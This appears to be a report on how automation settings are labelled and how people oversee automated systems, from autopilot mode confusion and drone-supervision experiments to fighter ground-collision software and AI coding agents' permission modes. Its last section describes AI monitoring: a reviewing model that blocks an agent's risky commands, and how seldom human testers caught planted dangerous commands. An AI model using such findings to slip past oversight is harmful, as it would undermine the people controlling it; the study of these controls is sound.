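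The designer could fix the problem by showing two labels, perhaps "go-around" and "go-around, no level-off", which would make the pilot's model larger but correct. Or the designer could change the system so that it always levels off at the selected height, and the pilot's original model would then be correct without a new label. Changing the system is the better repair if the engineering allows it. Training pilots to remember the exception is cheaper than either, but Javaux's account implies that they would soon start to forget it.

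Whether a model passes also depends on what the user needs to know. The simple model would pass if the pilot only needed to know whether the aircraft starts to climb when the switch is pressed. So a designer has to list the questions that matter before running the test, and an inadequate model can pass if the list leaves out a hard one.

The method needs an accurate description of the system, which was difficult to obtain for the 737. It also needs an accurate guess at what the user believes, and a tired pilot may be working from a cruder model than the one taught in training. A model that passes the test can still be hard to use, since one with 200 states could match the system perfectly and be impossible to remember.

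### Few labels and hidden behaviour

A short list of labels can make a complex system more confusing. The 737's VNAV mode follows the vertical path programmed into the flight computer. If the pilot has selected an altitude partway along that path, the aircraft levels off there and the display shows "ALT HOLD", although VNAV is still active. The pilot can tell that VNAV is still active only from the neighbouring label for thrust. Javaux adds that the display never shows the name of level change mode. In a climb, the pilot has to infer it from the combination of "N1" and "MCP SPD".

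Reusing the altitude hold label means one fewer item on the display, but the label then covers two conditions in which the aircraft will do different things next. An extra label would make the system easier to understand. Removing labels helps only when pilots can still predict from the remaining ones what the aircraft will do.

An accident near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992 shows how dangerous an ambiguous display can be. The crew of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in vertical speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree angle is a descent of just under 900 feet per minute, about a quarter of that rate. Gawron notes that the two settings looked very similar on the displays. The crew didn't recognize the problem in time, even though only two modes were involved and any pilot can explain the difference between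 an angle and a rate of descent.

### Whether the problem persists

Billings had already described accidents of this general kind in 1991. In an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode, which trims the aircraft to climb, while trying to land. Thinking they had switched the mode off, the pilots pushed the nose down, but the aircraft pitched up until it stalled and crashed.

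Accidents show that a failure is possible and how bad it can be, but not how often pilots confuse modes and recover. They also do not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Billings found no evidence that airline flying had become less safe since highly automated aircraft arrived, and some evidence that it had become safer.

The best official evidence that mode confusion persisted beyond the aircraft of the 1990s is the 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of the FAA and the industry. The group made 29 findings and 18 recommendations, and also recorded that airlines were giving up a single ladder of automation levels. One weakness it identified was that "autopilot mode confusion errors continue to occur", more than twenty years after Sarter and Woods began publishing and after a great deal of effort on training.

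More recent work suggests that the problem persists, though it doesn't measure how often pilots make errors. Groen, Mumaw and colleagues (2024) trained 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose autopilot failures in a moving simulator, because earlier research had found that pilots needed a better understanding of autopilot logic, especially in unusual situations. In *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy*, the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) asks for clear indications of any system that affects the aircraft's path or speed, and a way for pilots to override it instantly. The airlines' trade association (IATA) published the first edition of its *Flight Path Management Recommendations* in 2026. The new guidance suggests that industry bodies don't consider the problem solved.

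Better mode displays would probably fix only part of the problem. Mumaw and Billman note that in a number of accidents and incidents over the last 20 years, crews appear to have lost track of basics such as airspeed and bank. Pilots in the 747 study watched these much more than they watched the modes.

### From modes to levels of authority

An autopilot mode determines what the aircraft does, such as holding a height or climbing at a set rate, while a level of authority determines whether the computer may act and whether it must get the pilot's approval. Taylor would class altitude hold, vertical speed and go-around as automatic once a pilot has engaged them, so most of the confusion in these studies happened within one of his categories. That confusion is not evidence that pilots confuse automatic systems with semi-automatic ones, or that offering only three levels would prevent mistakes.

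Modes also change many times on an ordinary flight, whereas a pilot might set a level of authority at the briefing and leave it alone. So the studies apply to delegation settings only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where the level can change by itself, because the user then has the same problem as a pilot who hasn't noticed that the autopilot changed mode. It is weak for a fixed setting that always works the same way.

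Degani and Heymann's test transfers better than the error findings do because it applies to any system that a designer can describe as states and events. When the question is what happens if the pilot doesn't respond, Taylor's three labels all pass. PACT's "assisted" label fails because it covers both an approval rule and a veto rule, and Taylor's semi-automatic label would fail for the same reason if a designer extended it to include a veto. When the question is whether the pilot will be told about an action afterwards, Taylor's automatic label fails too.

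Javaux's mechanism suggests where a delegation setting might go wrong even if its labels pass. Under the Cognitive Cockpit's chaff contract, the computer may switch from releasing chaff automatically to only advising the pilot once less than 30% remains. A pilot who has flown fifty missions with plenty of chaff has seen the computer release it every time. Because the 30% condition has never applied, the pilot is most likely to have forgotten that part of the contract when a missile arrives and the computer waits for the pilot to act.

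## Experiments on approval, veto and delegation

Most of the autopilot studies concern systems that pilots have already switched on, but a designer choosing between Taylor's categories needs to compare a computer that waits for approval with one that only advises or one that acts without waiting for approval. Researchers have run experiments on this since the late 1990s, first with airline pilots and later mostly with people supervising several simulated drones at once.

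### What a pilot's approval is worth

An approval rule protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices that a proposal is bad and rejects it, even though the rule seems to keep the pilot in control.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice conflicts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions to change height, speed or route. Every descent contained a different conflict, and the pilot was supposed to notice it and stop the automation from going ahead.

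The experiment was done in anticipation of data link, which sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice. A feature called gating lets the pilot load a clearance directly into the flight computer. This saves typing, but a pilot who no longer types in the numbers has one less reason to think about them.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) divide the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong for the flight. It may break a regulation or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the clearance in a different way.

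The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when time was short, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss the ones where the automation did more than they expected.

Suppose, for example, that a controller clears an aircraft to fly directly to a point further along its route. The pilot checks the name of the point, finds it correct and approves the change. But the computer also deletes a height limit attached to one of the skipped points. To catch the mistake, the pilot would have had to look for a change that nobody had mentioned.

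Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. This fits what Javaux found about pilots' simplified rules. A pilot needs some expectation to judge a proposal against, and a pilot whose mental model leaves out the height limit won't expect the limit to matter.

Trust affected the results too. Olson's thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller to give a correct clearance has little reason to examine it. The effect of distrusting the automation is more surprising, because a suspicious pilot ought to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also knew less about how it normally behaved. Whatever the reason, warning pilots to be suspicious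 of the computer may not help much.

The conflicts were also far more frequent than in ordinary flying, where a pilot might approve hundreds of good clearances before seeing a bad one. Pilots would probably be less alert there than in the experiment. Olson and Sarter tested only the approval rule, so their results don't show whether pilots would have caught more conflicts under a veto rule.

### Approval compared with veto

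To see what the choice between the two rules depends on, suppose a computer makes 100 proposals, 8 of them bad. The operator looks at 80% of the proposals in time and spots half of the bad ones among those.

Under an approval rule, proposals lapse if the operator doesn't get to them. On average, this loses 18.4 good actions. The operator also approves 3.2 bad actions after looking at them and seeing nothing wrong. Under a veto rule, no good actions are lost, but 4.8 bad ones go through. These are the same 3.2, plus 1.6 that the operator never looks at.

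The approval rule therefore prevents 1.6 bad actions, but it also prevents 18.4 good ones. It is the better rule only if a bad action does more than 11.5 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. This threshold is the ratio of good proposals to bad ones, 92 to 8, so it doesn't depend on how many proposals the operator misses or how many mistakes the operator spots. If the computer were right 99 times in 100, a bad action would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as the loss of a good one to justify asking for approval.

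The approval rule looks rather poor in this calculation, but the calculation assumes that people check equally carefully under both rules. If people stop checking under a veto rule, the approval rule prevents more bad actions than these figures suggest. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper made an early comparison of manual control, an approval rule and a veto rule for several simulated aircraft. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) report in *Teammates Instead of Tools* that people performed best under the approval rule. They suggest that manual control did not reduce the operators' workload, while the most automated condition left them too far removed from the decisions.

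Rebensky and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They analysed results from 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible routes for a supply convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found, and somebody then had to label each picture as friendly, enemy or not a target. At the end of the mission, the participant chose the route that seemed free of enemies.

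Each mission lasted five minutes and produced 24 pictures, or one every 12.5 seconds. The participant also had to watch four camera feeds. The drones were set up to make mistakes. They flew past two of the 26 targets without taking a picture, and when they did the labelling, they mislabelled two of the other 24. The participants knew the drones were about 90% reliable.

Each participant flew one mission in each of four conditions. In the manual condition, the participant labelled every picture unaided. In the advice condition, a drone suggested a label and the participant selected one from a menu. In the approval condition, the drone's label was already selected and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the last condition, the drone applied the label itself and the participant could change it afterwards.

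Rebensky and colleagues call the last condition "veto", but the drone acts and then informs the participant. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, whereas a veto rule is level 6. The condition appears in the table as "act and report".

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Approval | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
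| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Approval and act-and-report both had higher accuracy, lower stress and lower workload than the other two conditions. The effect sizes (η², roughly the share of variation in scores associated with the condition) were 0.13 for accuracy, 0.12 for workload and 0.21 for stress. Approval and act-and-report didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures.

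The gains look smaller when we count targets. Without supervision, the drones in the act-and-report condition would have labelled 22 of the 26 targets correctly (84.6%). Participants in that condition averaged 88.5%, or about 23 targets if the scores cover all 26, so a person watching four drones for five minutes added roughly one correct target. People who did all the labelling themselves scored slightly lower than the drones would have alone.

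Rebensky and colleagues prefer the approval condition, which they think reduced the work while keeping people involved. Its advantage over act-and-report was mainly in catching the drones' mistakes, since participants corrected fewer wrong labels and found fewer missed targets when the drones acted first. This suggests that people check less when the computer doesn't wait for them, an effect the arithmetic above left out. But Rebensky and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, and each mission had only two wrong labels, so the evidence is limited. They also excluded six people whose trust or distrust was unusually far from the average, although such people may be the ones who check far too little or far too much.

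Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) used a true veto rule in a more recent study, *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*. They built an assistant that takes over a checklist when an engine's oil gets too hot and one of the two pilots is incapacitated. The display shows the next action with a countdown of five to ten seconds. If the remaining pilot doesn't interrupt, the assistant carries out the action and moves on.

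Four professional pilots tried the system in a simulator, in two groups. One group flew six scenarios and the other flew eight. The pilots disliked hearing the assistant narrate its actions, mainly because the narration could mask other cockpit sounds and delay urgent tasks. This is a problem for a veto rule because the pilot needs notice of each action, but notice at the wrong moment can mask something more important.

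While helping to design the assistant, the pilots also said it should handle checklist items and leave the larger decisions to them. They considered switching off an engine's master switch too significant for the system to do alone. So even within one checklist, they wanted the assistant to involve the pilot in some actions and do others on its own. The airline pilots surveyed earlier similarly accepted a veto more readily for less critical tasks. But four pilots' opinions can't establish how often a busy crew would fail to stop a wrong action within five seconds, which is the main thing to know about a veto rule.

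### Advice and automation bias

An advisory system is not necessarily safer than either rule, even though the human still has to act. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the aid hasn't reported it.

The drone experiment is a useful test of advice because the advice and approval conditions gave people the same information. In both, participants saw the drone's label for the type of target. The only practical difference was whether they had to select the label or just confirm it. Taylor would call the first arrangement advisory and the second semi-automatic.

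Although this difference was small, accuracy was about four percentage points higher with approval, and workload was lower. Advice was barely better than no help. Participants said they still had to examine each picture and select a label, so the suggestion saved them little time. They also rated advice the least effective of the four conditions.

But people corrected the drones' wrong labels less often as the drones took over more of the work. By that measure, advice did better than approval, although Rebensky and colleagues, in their discussion, credit approval with the best results on wrong labels. Selecting a label yourself probably makes you think about it a little more than pressing "confirm" does. If one wrong label could lead to an attack on friendly soldiers, the extra work of selecting labels might be worth it.

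Some of the difference between the conditions may also come from the wording of the messages rather than from who selected the label. In the advice condition, messages said that a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy. In the approval condition, they said that the drone had "marked" him as one. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made people wonder about the drone's reasons. An experimenter could test this by swapping the two words.

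The targets that the drones flew past test for the other kind of automation bias, because nothing on the display showed that they were there. Participants found more of them with advice or approval than in the manual condition, and the fewest when the drones acted first. In the manual condition, participants did all the labelling and were probably too busy to watch the cameras. When the drones acted first, participants had plenty of time to watch because they had almost no labelling to do, but they seem to have relied on the drones to find everything.

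Four of the 41 people chose a wrong route in the manual condition, and none did in the advice condition. The difference seems to favour advice, but it would be unwise to base a cockpit design on so few errors.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a series of US Air Force experiments in which people sometimes checked the automation too much and sometimes too little. The experiments used a simulation called ALOA, which lets researchers set the level of automation separately for each task. In one experiment, people planned routes for either one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking the work of an aid they knew was imperfect.

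In a later experiment, people at the higher level missed a routing error that appeared after a run of reliable trials. When they did more of the routing themselves, the aid's reliability affected them less. These results are compatible if people adjust their checking to what they have recently seen, so that frequent mistakes slow them down and they miss rare ones.

This makes it hard to say that advice is safer in general. Advice gives people more reason to examine what the computer has produced, but they may be too busy to do so properly. A designer could keep advice for the few decisions where a mistake would be disastrous and use approval for the rest. Rebensky and colleagues suggest advice for a missile strike and approval for ordinary reconnaissance.

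### Delegating by naming a play

The arrangements so far cover one action at a time. A person supervising four drones might prefer to hand over a whole job, such as searching a valley, instead of answering a question about every turn.

A Playbook interface works like a sports team's playbook, where the coach calls a play by name and the players already know the moves. For example, an operator might call a play named "search valley" for three drones. The computer breaks the play into smaller tasks, such as dividing the valley into strips, giving each drone a strip, planning the routes, pointing the cameras and bringing the drones home. It then breaks each task down further until it has commands that the drones can carry out.

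Before starting the play, the operator can set limits. For example, the drones might have to stay above 2,000 feet, avoid a village, land with 20% of their fuel left, and get approval before following a vehicle. The computer then looks for a plan within these limits. If there isn't one, it should report the problem and let the operator decide which limit to relax. An operator who cares about the order of the search can open that part of the plan, set the order, and leave the rest to the computer.

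This is close to how the Cognitive Cockpit team wanted pilots to instruct the computer, as they would a skilled crewmember. The operator also does not have to choose a level of automation for every task. They can name the play and one exception to it, and every step then runs automatically except following a vehicle, which needs approval.

Plays have their own problems. If the operator thinks "search valley" includes taking a second look at anything suspicious and the computer's version doesn't, the drones will fly home too early. The operator also has to remember what plays exist, and a list of forty might be harder to use than six levels of automation. And eventually something will happen that no play covers.

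Ruff and Calhoun describe an Air Force project called FLEX-IT that combined plays with finer kinds of control. An operator could fly a drone with a stick and throttle, start a whole play with a spoken command, or use something in between. The team interviewed drone operators about which plays would be useful, then showed storyboards and a demonstration to 19 operators. Their ratings and comments suggested that the controls were intuitive and easy to switch between.

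In a later evaluation, pilots and video game players spent 90-minute sessions using an expanded version for several drones. They still found the idea promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. These are opinions about a prototype, so they don't show that operators would perform better with it.

The team did measure one of the intermediate controls, called the "noodle". It appears on the map as a line coming out of the drone's nose. The operator bends it with the stick and throttle, and the drone then flies along it. Operators could usually draw a complex path in less than a minute, which saved about 90% of the attention time they were estimated to need to fly it by hand.

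The noodle is an argument against having too few settings, because an interface with only hand flying and complete plays would leave an operator with no quick way to specify an unusual path. But the noodle was compared with hand flying, and a simpler interface that let the operator click points on a map might save nearly as much time.

Another Air Force experiment looked at when the operator should step in during a sequence. When an operator switches from one drone's camera to another's, the new picture can be disorienting. The team built an aid that appears to fly the viewpoint out of the first picture, up to about 12,000 feet, and down into the second. In one version, the whole sequence ran by itself, with a two-second pause at the top. In another, the operator could look around from the top with a joystick and press a button to go down.

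The results favoured leaving the middle part to the operator. Ruff and Calhoun say a longer pause in the automatic version might work just as well, so the benefit may come from having more time to look around rather than from being in control. They call the joystick version "semi-automatic", although none of the computer's actions need the operator's approval. This is quite different from what a pilot who knew the word only from Taylor's definition would expect.

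### Who should change the level

Adaptive automation saves people the time they would spend choosing automation levels. Several ALOA experiments tested it with a task that involved analysing pictures from the drones. When a participant's performance on several tasks fell, the system raised the level of automation for the picture task.

People preferred the adaptive system to a fixed level of automation. They analysed the pictures better with it and did better on some of their other tasks. However, the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, which tended to keep people at a high level, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then changed the rule so that the level could fall more easily. People still worked faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and they spent more time at the lower levels.

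The system may have helped because it gave people more support when they needed it, or because any change of level made them slightly more alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) considered the second explanation in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They divided 24 participants into two groups. For one group the level changed with performance, and for the other it changed with time, whatever the person was doing. The groups' performance didn't differ significantly.

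The timing of the changes may still matter. An experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and the group with performance-based changes also had more changes. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up in which each person in one group gets exactly the changes that a partner in the other group triggered. If the two groups still performed equally well, designers would have little reason to make users learn a complicated rule for when the level changes.

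The Air Force researchers also compared adaptive control with adaptable control, in which people changed the level of the picture task themselves. With adaptable control, people did slightly better on a separate task of noticing changes, perhaps because choosing the level kept them more alert, but they took slightly longer to analyse the pictures. A designer could reasonably choose either method, depending on which task mattered more.

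In this experiment, highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, which let the automation go ahead unless they vetoed its recommendation. Less extraverted participants tended to choose the level that required their approval. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong. It suggests that two people with the same job may want different rules, so a designer who offered only one of these levels would displease some users. It would still be a poor reason to give each pilot a personality test.

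*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combines experiments on adaptive automation in industrial settings from 2000 to 2025. On the whole, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. According to the paper, trust was healthier when the system changed in response to events or the user's condition, made the change clear, and let the user override it quickly. Changes based on performance could do harm if badly timed or hard to understand.

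These conditions are hard to meet when the system changes the level because the user can't cope, as in the Cognitive Cockpit's storyboard.

### Mixed levels and the number of settings

The ALOA experiments also provide some evidence about simple control structures. In one experiment, people first assigned new jobs to their drones and then changed the drones' routes to suit. The researchers set each task to a low or high level of automation, which gave four combinations, two with the same level for both tasks and two with different levels.

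People completed both tasks faster when the levels matched. Because they reported a fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Matching levels again led to better performance on several tasks, while mode confusion caused errors when the levels were mixed. In a further experiment, with harder route checking and less reliable aids for both tasks, the level of one task could again affect performance on others.

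These experiments used only two levels, fewer than Taylor recommended, and people still lost track of them. Reducing the number of settings therefore doesn't guarantee that users will know which one is active. Giving related tasks the same setting may help more, because a person who remembers the setting for one task then knows it for the others.

This seems to conflict with the experience of the airlines that abandoned a single ladder of levels because pilots needed to combine levels freely. But the two drone tasks always came one after the other, and the second depended on the first. An airline pilot who controls thrust by hand while the autopilot follows a path is deliberately doing two things at once. A designer could link the settings for tasks that always occur together and leave the others separate.

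Even then, it isn't obvious what counts as the same level. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether a system that offers several ways to assign jobs is at the same level as one that offers several routes. Taylor's categories may help here, because "the computer waits for your approval" means the same thing for jobs and routes, while "medium automation" could mean many different things.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, tested whether people benefit from a setting for transparency, meaning how much the system reveals about its reasoning. More transparency helped people use the automation accurately, but letting them choose the amount made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed amount. The choice concerned information, though, and people may benefit more from choosing whether a computer can act without them.

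These experiments don't show how many settings a pilot should have, because none of them gave some people three levels to choose from and others six with the same automation. Rebensky and colleagues compared four levels, but their participants couldn't switch between them. The participants with adaptable control could switch, but the researchers compared them with people whose levels changed automatically, not with people who had fewer levels to choose from.

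Researchers could test this directly in a simulation like ALOA by giving half the participants three levels and the other half six. Within each half, some would set one level for all related tasks and others would set each task separately. If the six-level group made many more mode errors only when setting tasks separately, the designer could keep the extra levels and link the tasks. If they made more errors either way, there would be a good case for removing some levels, even if that meant losing the veto.

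## Systems in service: where simple settings work and where they fail

Some machines that people depend on at work already fit one of Taylor's categories closely. An F-16's software can pull the aircraft out of a dive without the pilot's approval. An airliner's computer can tell the crew to climb away from another aircraft, and an AI coding agent can ask a programmer for permission to run a command. The users of these systems face real consequences, which simulators can't fully reproduce. But they mostly choose their own settings or take what they are given. Nobody has randomly assigned them to different settings, so it is hard to tell how much the setting affects the results.

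### A computer that pulls up without asking

For years, the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots was flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 of these accidents, with 24 deaths, according to a flight-test specialist quoted in DefenceTalk.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of the aircraft and pulls it up before it hits the ground. It doesn't need the pilot's permission, so it is automatic in Taylor's sense. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. In the last two months of that year, two other F-16 pilots became disoriented and died, one over the Gulf of Mexico and one on a landing approach in the Middle East.

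A dive can leave too little time to consult the pilot. In one incident described by Fighter Sweep, a website about fighter aviation, the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed an aircraft covers about 1,100 feet a second, so a vertical dive would reach sea level in about eight seconds. The checklist assistant that Saunders and colleagues tested gave pilots five to ten seconds to object, which would have used up most or all of that time. An unconscious pilot also couldn't object. Popular Science reports two cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which F-16 pilots passed out under high acceleration and the software recovered their aircraft.

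The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because its count runs to a later date. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and claims that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths. However, this estimate relies on the developer's figures, and a dozen saves aren't enough to confirm it.

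Some saves are also better evidence than others. A pilot who was unconscious at low altitude would almost certainly have died without the software, but a disoriented pilot might have looked up a second later and recovered unaided, and there is no way to check. A list of saves also leaves out the times the software pulled up unnecessarily and the crashes it failed to prevent.

Comparing accident rates would be more informative. The Air Force couldn't install the software on every F-16 at once, so for a while some pilots flew with it and others without. An analyst could compare ground collisions per 100,000 flying hours in the two groups, allowing for differences in the missions they flew. There were only two or three such accidents a year before the system arrived, so the comparison would need several years of data.

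Pilots seem to like the system. The Fighter Sweep article reports informal interviews with a number of current and former F-16 pilots, all of whom liked it. One of the pilots quoted is the vice commander of a fighter wing, who might be expected to support the system in public. Still, this is a marked change from the reception Taylor and colleagues described, when it was hard to convince people of the need to override the pilot's authority.

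Pilots probably accept Auto GCAS partly because it does so little. It has one job, which nearly every pilot would want it to do, and it doesn't interfere during the rest of the flight. The pilot doesn't have to choose a level or answer a prompt during the dive. This supports Taylor's advice about simplicity, but that advice is much easier to follow for a system with one job than for an assistant that also handles routes, jamming and fuel.

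### Advice that pilots have to obey

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS tells the crew to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Taylor would call this an advisory system.

"Advisory" is a misleading word for TCAS. A pilot can decline a suggested route round a storm, but is expected to follow a TCAS command at once, because the crew of the other aircraft may be receiving the opposite command. If both pilots stopped to think of something better, they could easily fly towards each other.

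On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly the TCAS command itself. This moves the command from Taylor's advisory category to his automatic one without changing what the aircraft should do. The usual reason to keep a system advisory is that the human may know better. That reason mostly doesn't apply if the pilot's job is only to carry out an order quickly and accurately, so the autopilot is a sensible choice in that case.

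So the advisory category covers two quite different jobs for the human, one of which involves judgement. Pilots need to know which job they have, and they can't learn that from Taylor's label.

### The settings of AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes that the user can switch between during a session. The table shows the main ones.

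| Mode | What the agent may do | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files, explores and writes a plan, but normally doesn't edit the code until the user approves | Advisory, then semi-automatic |
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network | Semi-automatic |
| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder without asking | Automatic inside the folder |
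| Auto | Acts without routine prompts, while a second AI model reviews its actions | Automatic |
| Bypass permissions | Acts with almost no checks | Automatic |

The modes fit Taylor's categories fairly well, but their names don't match his terms. Manual mode is semi-automatic by his definition, because the agent does the work once the user agrees. This mode is called "default" in the settings file, although recent versions normally start in auto mode. None of the modes in the table is a veto rule. A user can interrupt the agent at any time but doesn't get a fixed period to object before each action.

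In auto mode, one model needs permission from another, an arrangement Taylor didn't describe. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or look destructive. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. This switch makes auto mode a form of adaptive automation, and the user may suddenly have to answer questions about a task they had stopped following.

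Some of the controls can mislead users in ways a pilot would recognize. Pressing Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode, but if a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it. The 737's altitude hold switch caused similar trouble. Approving a plan also changes the mode, so a single approval can both accept the plan and let the agent carry it out without further prompts. A user who has enabled all the optional modes passes through bypass permissions on the way to auto. A status bar always shows the active mode, but users can overlook it.

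As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the company's coding agent, Codex, had one setting for what it could reach and another for when it had to ask permission. Claude Code's modes combine the two. Codex's sandbox, an enclosed area enforced by the operating system, could be read-only, allow edits within the project folder, or be switched off. The agent could ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needed to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. Its requests could go to the user or to a reviewing agent.

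Three sandbox settings and three approval policies make nine combinations, or fifteen with the choice of reviewer, which matters only if the agent can ask for approval. Most users don't need to see these. A menu under the text box offers the default permissions, full access or a custom configuration. PACT seemed to be aiming for this kind of simple top layer over a complicated system. It works better here because users can remember the default, which lets the agent work freely inside the folder but requires it to ask before leaving.

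*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares agents from many makers and finds the same rule about the sandbox boundary in GitHub Copilot. Google's Gemini CLI has a restricted mode that asks about every action. Designers at different companies have settled on a few settings based largely on who gives permission. This mildly supports Taylor's idea that people find these distinctions natural, though the designers may also have copied one another.

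*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, provides a little evidence on finer levels. The researchers first drafted a question about five levels of autonomy defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Developers who tested it found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The NASA survey team had simplified its question about levels for a similar reason. But only three developers took part in the coding-agent trials. Their difficulty was in telling the roles apart rather than in the number of levels, which stayed at five.

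### When permission becomes routine

An approval rule depends on people reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through without reviewing each command.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether people are paying attention. If 97% of the requests were harmless, someone who studied every one would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people are paying attention, a researcher has to know which requests people should have refused.

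In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
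|---|---|
| Both the tester and the reviewing model | 137 |
| Only the reviewing model | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring the tester's approval as well as the model's would therefore have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had missed conflicts in clearances they approved, but the coding testers approved commands that were plainly dangerous.

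This is the best evidence in the section on how well an approval rule works, because people and software faced the same commands, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than a programmer whose own files were at risk. The study also measured only how many dangerous commands the people and the software stopped. It needed to count the harmless commands they blocked too, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% despite being useless. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it then made the default.

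Its data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference could come from which sessions the system flagged. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of 10,000 auto sessions, and found serious harm in 6 of the manual sessions and 10 of the auto ones. Auto mode would look safer, at 2.5% against 6%, even though more of its sessions were harmful.

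Users also chose their own modes. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more harm even if approval prevents some of it. Anthropic controls the starting mode, so it could remove this problem fairly easily by assigning that mode at random to willing users.

Many users had been removing the prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let at least some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Two users can both see "manual mode on" in the status bar while one's agent asks before running a Python script and the other's doesn't. Unlike the 737's rules, these exceptions were written by the users themselves, but the label still fails Degani and Heymann's test for anyone who has forgotten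 them.

In a study by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 developers reported the same habit, often approving at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

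Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were, if anything, less careful. Among them, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to explain it. The sample wasn't representative and the developers were describing their own behaviour, but the results suggest that more warnings about the dangers would do little to make people read the prompts.

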